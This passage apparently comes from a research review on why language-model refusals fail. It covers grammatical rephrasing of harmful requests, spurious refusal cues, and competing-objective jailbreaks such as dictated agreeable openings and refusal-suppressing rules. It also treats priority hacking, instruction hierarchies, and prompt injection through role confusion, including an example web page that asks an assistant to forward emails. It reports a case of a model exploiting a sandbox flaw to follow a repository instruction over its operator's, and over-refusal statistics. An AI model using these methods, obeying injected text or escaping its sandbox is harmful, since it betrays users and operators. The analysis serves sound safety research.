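4. From these, they picked by hand the features whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing. They then strengthened or weakened one at a time while the model read a prompt and recorded how it replied.

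The most effective feature, in layer 5, is labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Without intervention, the model answered 97 harmful prompts across the seven non-imperative forms. When this feature was strengthened, the model refused all 97. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned an average of only 18% of the answers into refusals.

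Weakening the feature had much less effect. The model had refused all 100 harmful commands. With the feature suppressed, it stopped refusing 23 of them but gave harmful answers to only 8. In one case, it was told to argue for something monstrous and instead wrote a lament about how terrible it would be.

Klerings and colleagues infer that the model refuses when signs of harm and signs of a command occur together. Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it had previously answered. But a command alone is not enough. In a separate check on 60 everyday requests phrased as commands, three larger models almost never refused.

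The comparison between 100% and 18% overstates the evidence for grammar's role. The researchers chose the grammar feature because it raises the refusal signal, and set its strength so that the signal crossed the threshold for refusal. They did not choose the random features for this effect. A fairer control would use features unrelated to grammar that raise the signal just as much.

The labels of the other effective features also suggest a different interpretation. Two that flipped more than 90% of harmful answers to refusals respond to phrases beginning with "how to", which are not commands. The researchers repeated the search in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where strengthening one feature in each model flipped 97% and 98% of answers, respectively. These features are labeled "instructions" and "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions". All of these labels involve someone wanting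 to be told how to do something, which concerns the aim of a request more than its grammatical mood. Klerings and colleagues treat the labels as rough summaries. Their experiment shows that the models use a cue that tends to accompany commands, but leaves it uncertain whether that cue is grammatical.

### Where the cue comes from

Harmful training examples also contain harmless elements. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. The cabinet, the office and the phrase "explain the steps" are all harmless, but if the model only ever sees them followed by a refusal, it may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

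To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training examples so that only the harmless elements remained. They then took an open Llama 3 model whose refusals had already been removed and fine-tuned it on the original examples mixed with ordinary answered requests. The model refused 4% of the harmless rewrites before this training and 71% afterwards. It refused 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped several of the original details, so the effect weakened as the wording moved away from the training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes such spillover to the training updates. Each update that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes in a similar way.

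Grammatical form could become a cue in the same way. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data of three open model families and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the data for Olmo 3, depending on the stage of training, 59% to 81% for Apertus, and 60% to 82% for Tulu 3. Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

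These figures alone do not explain why a command should make refusal more likely. Most of the commands are harmless and come with a helpful answer, so a model that learned from simple frequencies would associate commands with helping. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 are also more evenly split between commands and questions than the data as a whole, which makes the effect more puzzling. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rest of the data outweighs this. Alternatively, models may get a lot of practice at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, and default to answering when a harmful request comes in a rarer form. This explanation is close to the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues proposed.

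Other evidence shows that commands can make models more compliant with harmful requests. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split 2,134 harmful requests into their harmful core and the phrase that sets the style of the answer, such as the imperative "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the phrase was present. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the phrases that had this effect were more common in the instruction-tuning data.

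The two results are compatible, because Xiao and colleagues compared a command with a bare noun phrase, which doesn't ask for anything in particular. A model given only a topic may reply with general remarks. But the results rule out the simple explanation that commands cause refusals. The effect of a grammatical form seems to depend on what usually followed it in training.

### Retraining with more varied examples

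The strongest evidence that the training data matters comes from an experiment in which Klerings and colleagues varied it. They gave three copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model one round of supervised fine-tuning on a tenth of the Tulu 3 data. The first copy's data contained no safety examples. For the second, 1% of the data was safety examples phrased as commands, and for the third, the safety examples came in a mixture of forms. The percentages below are ASR@10.

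| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

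Safety examples phrased as commands taught the model to refuse harmful commands but barely reduced how often it answered the conditional versions. Mixing the forms cut the success rate for conditional requests from 85% to 8%. The second column also shows the separate effects of two changes that the past-tense experiment had combined. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the success rate from 0% to 38%, and putting the question in the past tense raised it to 58%.

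The mixture weakened refusals of harmful commands. These succeeded against the third model 23% of the time, while the second model always refused them. Klerings and colleagues think this is because the third model was trained on fewer refused commands, while the rest of its training still rewarded it for obeying commands. They think more training data might reduce the effect.

The first column complicates their explanation, because the model fine-tuned without any safety examples already gave harmful answers to 90% of the conditional requests and only 38% of the commands. The base model may have learned some refusals from web text, or the different forms may simply draw out different kinds of answer. Either way, training on refused commands widened an existing gap from 52 points to 85.

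Diversifying the safety data also risks more over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refused past-tense requests and ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal of borderline requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% refusals, the attack stopped working, but over-refusal reached 22%, and at 30% refusals it reached 61%. Klerings and colleagues report attack success for their retrained models and say that general ability barely changed, but they do not report over-refusal.

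Xue and colleagues added harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, each with a helpful answer, to the training data. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 generic harmless examples. Their Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems after training with the generic examples, but 1% after training with the matched ones. With the matched examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 1% to 8%.

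Grammatical form stops being a useful cue for refusal only when refusals are equally common among training examples of every form, which requires both harmful and harmless examples in each. Xiao and colleagues apply part of this idea to style by adding safety examples in whatever styles the rest of the fine-tuning data uses. However, developers can only balance the features they have thought of. Klerings and colleagues accept this limit and present their retraining as a test of the cause, not as a general fix.

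### Syntactic templates

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model can rely on a question's syntax instead of its meaning. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in training data. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A model that answers "France" may have understood the question, or it may have learned that the answer to questions with this template is usually a country. To distinguish the two, they kept the template but removed the meaning, asking "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The model still answered "France".

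That example is more extreme than their typical result. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on artificial sentences in which each kind of fact had its own template. When they replaced key words with their opposites, the models completed at least 90% of the sentences with the original answer. When they filled the same template with random words, the models gave the original answer 13% to 24% of the time. Using a template that belonged to another kind of fact cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, so the models did rely partly on the template.

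Shaib and colleagues then tested whether templates affect refusal. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to OLMo 2 7B, which refused 40% of them unmodified. They then took a line from a set of training exercises in step-by-step reasoning that contained no refusals, and added it before or after each request. The refusal rate fell to 2.5% when the exact line came before the request. They also tested altered versions of the line, and repeated the experiment with a line from mathematics exercises. The table gives the refusal rate in each case.

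| Version of the added line | Keeps the syntax? | Reasoning line before | Reasoning line after | Mathematics line before | Mathematics line after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Yes | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | Yes | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Opposites | Yes | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words | Yes | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | No | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

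The largest drop in refusals, to 2.5%, depended on the exact words, which had appeared repeatedly in the model's training. The synonym version kept the syntax and most of the meaning but left refusals at 35.7%. A paraphrase with different syntax had almost the same effect, at 34.9%. Syntax may still contribute something, because the opposites and the random words, which also kept the syntax, roughly halved refusals when they came first. However, odd text in front of a request could also have that effect.

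The results for the mathematics lines fit the theory even less well. Shaib and colleagues say these lines reduce refusals to a lesser degree, but eight of the ten refusal rates are higher than the model's 40% rate without any added line.

A familiar line from a training exercise also gives the model a task. The model may have treated the harmful request as material for that task, in which case the instruction in the line would explain the 2.5% refusal rate. That rate counts only refusals, so a model that did the exercise and ignored the harmful request would count as not refusing. Shaib and colleagues print several harmful answers that they obtained in this way, but their table doesn't show how common those were.

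### What else a rewrite changes

Klerings and colleagues' test is better controlled because it adds no second task and asks for the same information each time, but it may not keep everything else the same. Many of the original requests ask for a finished piece of writing. If the command is "Write a guide to baking bread", a conditional version might be "If someone wanted to write a guide to baking bread, how would they go about it?" A model can answer that question with advice on writing a guide, without writing the guide itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this with the o1 models, which sometimes explained in general terms how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself.

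Whether current models refuse a request can depend heavily on what it asks them to produce. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5, rewrote 265 refused requests to ask for something different. The models consistently answered 263 of the new versions, compared with about 29 expected from chance variation if rewriting had made no difference. Klerings and colleagues, by contrast, meant to keep the requested product the same, but a grammatical rewrite that accidentally changed it could produce what looks like an effect of grammar. Testing only requests for an explanation, where a command and a question ask for the same product, would remove much of this doubt.

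Even then, a hypothetical question about "someone" may sound more like curiosity than a command does. A model that infers a harmless purpose from this is interpreting the request, perhaps too generously. That is a different fault from having learned to refuse only commands, and more varied training examples may not fix it.

All the experiments on mood used English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the refusal direction carries over between languages. The cues that feed into it may not carry over, since languages mark commands and hypotheticals differently.

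The commercial models in the past-tense experiment date from 2024, and Klerings and colleagues tested only open ones. They also tried two defences developed by other researchers. One trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, but in Gemma 2 9B this narrowed the gap between forms only from 25 to 19 points. The other, called circuit breakers, scrambles the model's internal state when it detects harm. It worked well on harmful commands, but harmful requests in other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals without triggering it. Models with this defence also refused more harmless requests. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which scores answers rather than prompts, might do better, but none of the 16 models came from OpenAI.

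## Instructions and values that conflict

A request with clear grammar and meaning can still conflict with another instruction or with the model's training. People often discuss three such conflicts together, although each has a different remedy.

A single user can give contradictory instructions. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the morning's emails without the senders' names, and then asks who sent the email about a deadline. The assistant can follow the later instruction, keep to the earlier one, or ask which the user prefers. Neither instruction outranks the other, but the user can easily settle the conflict.

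Instructions can also come from parties of different rank. Suppose the operator of a cooking website tells its assistant to reply only in English, and a user asks for a reply in French. An instruction hierarchy is meant to teach the assistant whose instruction counts for more.

In the third case, a consistent instruction from one person conflicts with a value the model acquired in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Nobody has told the model to add caveats, but its training also rewarded honesty.

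Most jailbreaks are conflicts of this third kind. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats them as the second kind, in which a user's instruction tries to override a system instruction to be safe. That description fits best when the operator has written such an instruction. If the model's caution comes only from training, the prompt contains no higher-ranked safety instruction for a hierarchy to enforce.

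### The 2023 experiments

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested their competing objectives hypothesis by using it to design jailbreaks. One instructed the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. Another jailbreak restricted the wording of the reply to rule out the usual refusals.

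Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, one of which was to send the request unaltered, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests and labelled the responses by hand. The table shows how often each prompt got an on-topic answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% |
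| Dictated opening, agreeable | 22% | 0% |
| Dictated opening, neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Wording rules that discourage refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Most successful combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are controls. With only 32 requests, the difference between the two openings on GPT-4 is seven successes against two. The reversed rules are more informative, because GPT-4 answered eight requests under the original rules and none under the reversed rules, which encouraged apologies and disclaimers.

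The combinations did far better, but they also encoded the text, in addition to using the two techniques that exploit a conflict. Their success therefore supports the two 2023 hypotheses together and does not show how much the conflict contributed. GPT-4 and Claude both refused a further 317 requests, generated by GPT-4, when asked plainly. At least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

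Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict is part of what training optimises. They pointed to InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4's training was based. In simplified form, its training maximised

reward − *β* × (drift from the earlier model) + *γ* × (fit to pre-training text)

The reward reflects human preferences, including the preference for safe answers, and *β* and *γ* set the weight of the other two terms. Training a larger model on the sum of these three terms still involves a tradeoff between safety and resemblance to ordinary text.

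Training against particular attacks did not remove the problem either. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other techniques still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request presented as role-play.

The argument shows that a trade-off between helpfulness and safety persists, but models need not sacrifice safety, and developers can change how training combines the two scores. If the scores are added, enough helpfulness can make up for a safety penalty. OpenAI's safe-completion training prevents this by multiplying them, at least for prompts that occur in training and answers that the grader scores correctly.

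In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, attacks on the best-defended models no longer succeeded close to 100% of the time. Results also differed widely between flagship models, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that capability alone does not make a model safe.

### Millière's argument

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) turns the idea of competing objectives into a general argument, with five premises, about why safety training fails.

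1. Training instils several norms in a model, chiefly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.
2. In some contexts, these norms demand things that the model cannot do together.
3. Whatever the model does in such a context violates at least one norm.
4. The model does not weigh the norms by reasoning about them. The prompt's wording and framing activate one disposition more strongly than the others, and that one prevails.
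5. The attacker writes the prompt.

An attacker can therefore construct a context in which the model prioritizes something else over harmlessness. Millière also includes prompts that prevent a conflict by making harmlessness seem irrelevant, as a fictional setting might.

The third premise is weaker than it sounds. Millière borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident has violated a prima facie duty but still acted rightly. Similarly, a model that always put harmlessness first would violate helpfulness whenever the two conflicted, and the attacker would gain nothing.

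The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise. Millière supports it by pointing out that preference training rewards particular kinds of response to particular kinds of prompt. The trained behaviour generalises to similar prompts but not to a conflict the developers did not foresee. He also cites research suggesting that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

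People face such conflicts too. A fraudster who poses as a colleague with an urgent deadline makes an employee's duty to help conflict with the duty to protect confidential files. Millière thinks people resist such manipulation better than language models do because they can stop to consider the consequences and look for another way to help. They tend to fail when they are hurried, stressed or overloaded.

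One objection is that the model doesn't notice that the attacker's story is absurd. Millière replies that some successful stories are plausible, and that a model can usually identify an implausible one when asked. If he is right, the model understands the prompt but gives the wrong consideration too much weight.

For his own evidence, he used DeepSeek's public chat service to try three prompts built on conflicts between norms on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from the garden-path tests. The model's written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the answer still contained the harmful material. In another conversation, the model refused in its answer, but its reasoning, which DeepSeek displays to the user, already contained the material.

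These are individual conversations with one model, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. Results from R1 also don't test the obvious remedy, which is to teach models to reason about safety. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and a model could learn to solve those without learning to reason about safety.

The obvious remedy is to train a model to deliberate over written safety policies. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Developers fine-tune the model on reasoning that refers to the relevant policy, then use reinforcement learning with a judge model that has access to the policies. Millière calls this promising because OpenAI's o1 became better at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

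He does not think it solved the problem. On StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark, o1 outperformed the older GPT-4o but still failed against 28% of attacks. On Gray Swan Arena, a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

Those results concern an early reasoning model. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in FAR.AI's tests, but the tests don't separate the effect of deliberation from that of OpenAI's other safeguards. Even better reasoning can't fully solve the problem, because a model that weighs every norm correctly can still help a liar if it accepts the liar's account of the facts.

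### The priority graph

To describe how context changes a model's choices, Tang and colleagues represent its priorities as a directed graph. Each point, or node, is an instruction or a value. An arrow, or edge, runs from *A*₁ to *A*₂ if the model favours *A*₁ when it must choose between them in a context *C*.

More formally, the model produces a decision *D* with probability *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*D* | *A*₁, *A*₂, *C*), where θ stands for its weights. The edge exists if

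*M*(*D*, *A*₁, *C*) > *M*(*D*, *A*₂, *C*)

where *M* measures how far the decision favours each option. Tang and colleagues deliberately leave *M* undefined, since it could be a log-probability or a more complicated score.

The context includes the user, the earlier conversation, the time, and any information from outside tools. A model might put creativity above factual accuracy for a novelist and reverse the order for a researcher. The arrow between the two values would then change direction, so no single graph describes the model in every context.

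The arrows can also form a loop. An assistant might put accuracy above kindness, kindness above brevity, and brevity above accuracy. None of the three is its highest priority, so the outcome depends on which two the prompt brings into conflict. Someone who wanted an inaccurate answer could get it by insisting on a very short response.

Tang and colleagues call an attack on this structure "priority hacking". The attacker finds a worthy value that the model ranks above safety in some context, and presents a harmful request as a way to serve it. In their example, a user claims to be exposing a polluter and appeals to justice to get help with a deception.

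They proposed the attack but report no experiment or success rate, and they did not measure a graph for any model. Their suggested defence is also untested. The model would check any claim that would justify a risky request against trusted sources, such as news archives, before acting on it, and would fall back on a safe default order if the claim proved false. This would catch some invented stories, but it would also turn away a real journalist whose story had not yet appeared, and it would not stop an attacker who built a request around a true event.

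The graph also explains less than it seems to, because some graph will fit whatever a model does if *M* is undefined and any arrow can change with the context. To make predictions, researchers would have to measure the arrows on one set of prompts and show that they hold on another. They could also count loops. With three values, a model with a fixed ranking would never produce a loop, while a model that settled each of the three pairs by a coin toss would produce one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are loops.

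Some preferences seem to persist across prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 models on conflicts between values. Claude models consistently prioritised ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The patterns were more mixed for other values, such as business effectiveness. These averages show that different companies' models have different preferences, but they do not show that an attacker could use those preferences to overcome a refusal.

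### Ranking the sources of instructions

In an instruction hierarchy, the operator's system prompt usually outranks the user's instructions, which outrank text that a tool returns, such as a web page. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to train models to follow such a hierarchy in 2024.

Developers build example conversations in which instructions of different rank either agree or clash. They reward the model for following both instructions when they agree, and for replying as if the lower-ranked one were absent when they clash. On the cooking website, the model should follow a user's request for a shorter recipe but ignore the request for French. From many examples, it learns to give more weight to text that the conversation format marks as the operator's.

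Both kinds of example are necessary. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that ignores all lower-ranked text is not following the hierarchy properly, because much of that text is compatible with the task. It adds that rank only settles conflicts between authorized instructions. For example, someone authorized to assign a task may not be authorized to cancel it.

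The paper also recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in 2026. OpenAI had told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed an instruction in a public code repository to submit them to that repository. After about an hour, it found a flaw in its sandbox that let it do so. The repository's instruction had no authority over the task and was not disguised as the operator's.

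McCauley, Kan and Martin, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, ran the broadest recent test of how well models follow the hierarchy (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In one, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. In others, text returned by a tool contains instructions to change the language of a reply or take an action that the user never requested. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

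| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On control tasks without conflicting instructions, the models averaged 96.6% and 98.3% on the two halves of the test, so a general inability to follow instructions does not explain most of the failures. When the user challenged the system prompt, results also varied with the kind of rule. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time on average, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time.

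On a matched set of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to disregard attempts to override the rule. A stricter version scored 85.0%, but it also required a scripted refusal, so models may not have broken the original rule more often. The gain from emphatic wording qualifies Millière's fifth premise, because the attacker and the operator each write part of the context.

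Smaller tests show that some models have barely learned the hierarchy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence on the larger models. The conflicts concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, and it is not known whether the results apply to conflicts about safety.

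Part of the problem may lie in the models that developers use to grade answers. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) had such models choose between two responses, and they often chose the one that followed the user and violated the system prompt. On a subset of tasks with many of these conflicts, most of the grading models did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used one of them to reward answers would be training a model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

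How well a model obeys an instruction hierarchy is an indirect measure of its resistance to jailbreaks. A model can rank the operator above the user perfectly and still answer a harmful request that the operator never mentioned. It can also answer a request that the operator has forbidden. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can give the user's request too much weight internally, so that an unsafe request overrides the system prompt.

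### Contradictions in the published rules

The documents that developers write to define good behaviour contain rules of equal rank that conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its rules into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Rules at a higher level override those at a lower one, but this order doesn't settle conflicts between rules at the same level.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for inconsistent rules in the 18 August 2026 version of the specification. They split the document into 405 rules, each stating when it applies and what the model must then do. Two rules of the same level are inconsistent if, in some possible situation, both apply and no response satisfies both. This test takes into account examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document, because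 they often resolve an apparent conflict.

The researchers grouped related rules and had Claude Opus 5 check each group five times. For each conflict it reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why the rest of the document did not resolve it. The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions.

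One of the five cases involves a developer whose software needs only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule tells the model to return the translation without comment, and another tells it to point out false premises. In a second case, a user wants comments added to a piece of broken code. The model must leave the rest of the code unchanged but also return code that runs.

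At least one of the five may not meet Xie and colleagues' own definition. In it, a mother describes putting a child at risk and asks to be told that she is not a bad mother. One rule allows the model to be polite to spare her feelings, and another forbids flattery. The model can decline to reassure her without breaking either rule, because the first only gives permission.

An attacker could gain very little from these conflicts. The one closest to a safety question involves a fictional speech defending slavery. Under one rule the model should condemn human rights violations, and under another it should not impose a viewpoint on creative work. None of the accepted conflicts was among the 190 root rules, which have the highest authority. The search may have missed some conflicts, though, and a model may not have learned the rules even if they are consistent.

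Zhang and colleagues looked for flaws in an earlier version of the Model Spec by generating more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and collecting answers from 12 models. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. When the models' scores for a request were widely spread, the researchers treated this as a sign of unclear guidance.

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged whether five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, had complied with the Model Spec. All five failed to comply on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of a sample where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other. Some of these requests exposed rules that contradict each other. The judges also often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of their disagreement came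 from reading the same rule differently.

Xie and colleagues object that this evidence is indirect. Models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and if every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, the contradiction will not show up in the results. All five models could also break a clear rule.

A flawed rule can still affect a model through training. *Mind the Gap* (2026), summarising earlier research, explains that when principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion in determining which one prevails. The model learns from these choices, which may favour different principles in different contexts. This would produce context-dependent priorities like those Tang and colleagues describe, but neither study of the Model Spec tested whether an attacker could exploit them.

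### Confusion or a ranking

When a model answers a harmful request in one of these conflicts, it may have failed to work out what it should do, or it may have processed both demands and consistently prioritized the wrong one. The distinction matters to developers because a more capable model should be less easily confused but could apply a bad ranking more consistently. It also matters to attackers, who can plan around a ranking. The two explanations predict different results when a tester changes one thing about the prompt.

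| Change to the test | If the model is confused | If the model has a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | The outcome varies | The same side usually wins |
| Keep the number of rules but reverse what they ask for | The model still fails | The model refuses again |
| Strengthen the competing reason without adding complexity | Little changes | Harmful answers become more common |
| Ask the model what conflicts with what | It often misidentifies the conflict | It usually identifies the conflict |

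No row is decisive on its own. A model's answers will also vary from one try to the next if it ranks two values almost equally, and a model may describe a conflict correctly when asked about it but overlook it while answering a prompt that contains it.

Wei and colleagues' reversed rules are the closest match to the second row. Tang and colleagues suggest that the effort of following many prohibitions can lead a model to bypass its safety training. If that effort were the whole cause, a similar list of reversed rules should also have produced some harmful answers, but GPT-4 gave none. The content of the rules therefore mattered, which favours competing priorities over overload as the explanation. However, the test covered only 32 requests, and a prohibition may be harder to follow than a suggestion to apologise.

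Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user over the system prompt, and that its activations predicted in advance which one it would follow. Shifting the activations towards the system prompt's side raised the model's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. This suggests that an internal process settles the conflict, but activations could also predict a model's choice if it chose for an irrelevant reason. The researchers tested the intervention on one model and four harmless conflicts.

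Zhao and colleagues found that some models still register a request as harmful while answering it, which is also evidence against the explanation that the models are simply confused. The safety concern in R1's reasoning is further evidence against it, if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The third row would be the most direct test of Millière's and Tang's accounts. A researcher could keep the harmful request and the prompt's length fixed and vary only the claimed benefit of answering. If the model ranks values by context, it should refuse less often as the claimed benefit grows, and start refusing again when the same number of words describes a trivial benefit.

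## Uncertainty about who is speaking

An instruction hierarchy works only if the model can tell who gave each instruction. A model could understand an instruction on a web page and always rank users above web pages, but still obey the page if it mistook the page's text for the user's.

### One stream of tokens

A base model may continue a question with more questions, so early users typed "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later turned these labels into chat templates, which software applies to a conversation before the model reads it. The model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and the template puts role tags around each part. These tags are special tokens that the software adds and the user does not control.

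*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's replies, its own reasoning, and the output of tools such as a web browser. The instruction hierarchy covers the system prompt, the user and tool output. The model's own reasoning also has authority, because the model is meant to act on what it concludes.

An outsider who writes a web page controls its style but not its tag. In this example, a user has asked a gardening assistant to summarise a page whose last two lines aren't written like a web page.

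| Text | Role according to the tag | Role suggested by the style |
|---|---|---|
| Help visitors with gardening questions. | System | System |
| Could you summarise this page about tomatoes for me? | User | User |
| Tomatoes need six to eight hours of sun a day. | Tool output | Tool output |
| Thanks! Could you also tell me when to plant basil? | Tool output | User |
| Need to add basil dates. Keep it brief. | Tool output | The model's reasoning |

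The basil question is grammatically clear, but it could belong to the web page or to the user, just as "that the library published" could attach to "list" or to "atlases" in the library example. This structural ambiguity is in the conversation rather than the sentence, and it exists only for a reader who gives weight to style. Software that relied only on the tags would find a single structure.

An attacker can gain more from ambiguity about who is speaking than from a sentence that can be parsed in two ways, because the model doesn't have to interpret the prompt inconsistently for the attack to work. The request is the same under both readings, so the model only has to be consistently wrong about who is making it. If a web page contains a request to forward the user's emails and the assistant attributes it to the user, the assistant will treat the request as legitimate and send the emails.

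### Role probes

A model that follows instructions in a web page may have misidentified the speaker, or it may have identified the speaker correctly and ignored the instruction hierarchy. The output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues built role probes to measure which role a model's activations represent.

Style and tags nearly always agree in real conversations. User tags tend to contain questions, and reasoning tags tend to contain clipped notes. A probe trained on such conversations could score well by recognising style alone and reveal nothing about the tags. The harmfulness probes in *False Sense of Security* failed in this way.

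Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the content constant. They took 250 passages of ordinary text from pre-training collections and made five versions of each, one in each role's tags, for a total of 1,250 sequences. Because the five versions have the same wording, a probe can distinguish them only by the tags' effect on the model's activations. They also added filler text so that the probe could not infer a passage's role from its position, and they excluded the activations at the tags themselves.

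At each token *t*, the probe converts the activations *h*<sub>t</sub> into a probability for each role. The probability for the user's role is called Userness:

Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*<sub>t</sub>)

Toolness, Systemness and CoTness are the same measure for tool output, the system prompt and the model's reasoning, or chain of thought.

The first test used a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's questions 3%, so the probes worked on real dialogue even though their training data contained none. The researchers then removed all the tags. A probe that responded only to tags should have had nothing to detect, but the reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning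 averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness.

They repeated the test on four open models using messages from 200 real conversations. The table shows how the probes scored the users' messages inside the correct tags and inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
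| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags determined the representation, Userness in tool tags would be close to zero.

These percentages need careful interpretation because the probe must divide its probability among the roles, and it has no category for a web page that contains something a user might have said. A person reading a letter printed in a newspaper knows that it sounds like a letter and that it is part of the newspaper, and a model might also represent both facts. The low Toolness scores show that style dominates the direction the probe measures, but the model could still represent the true source elsewhere.

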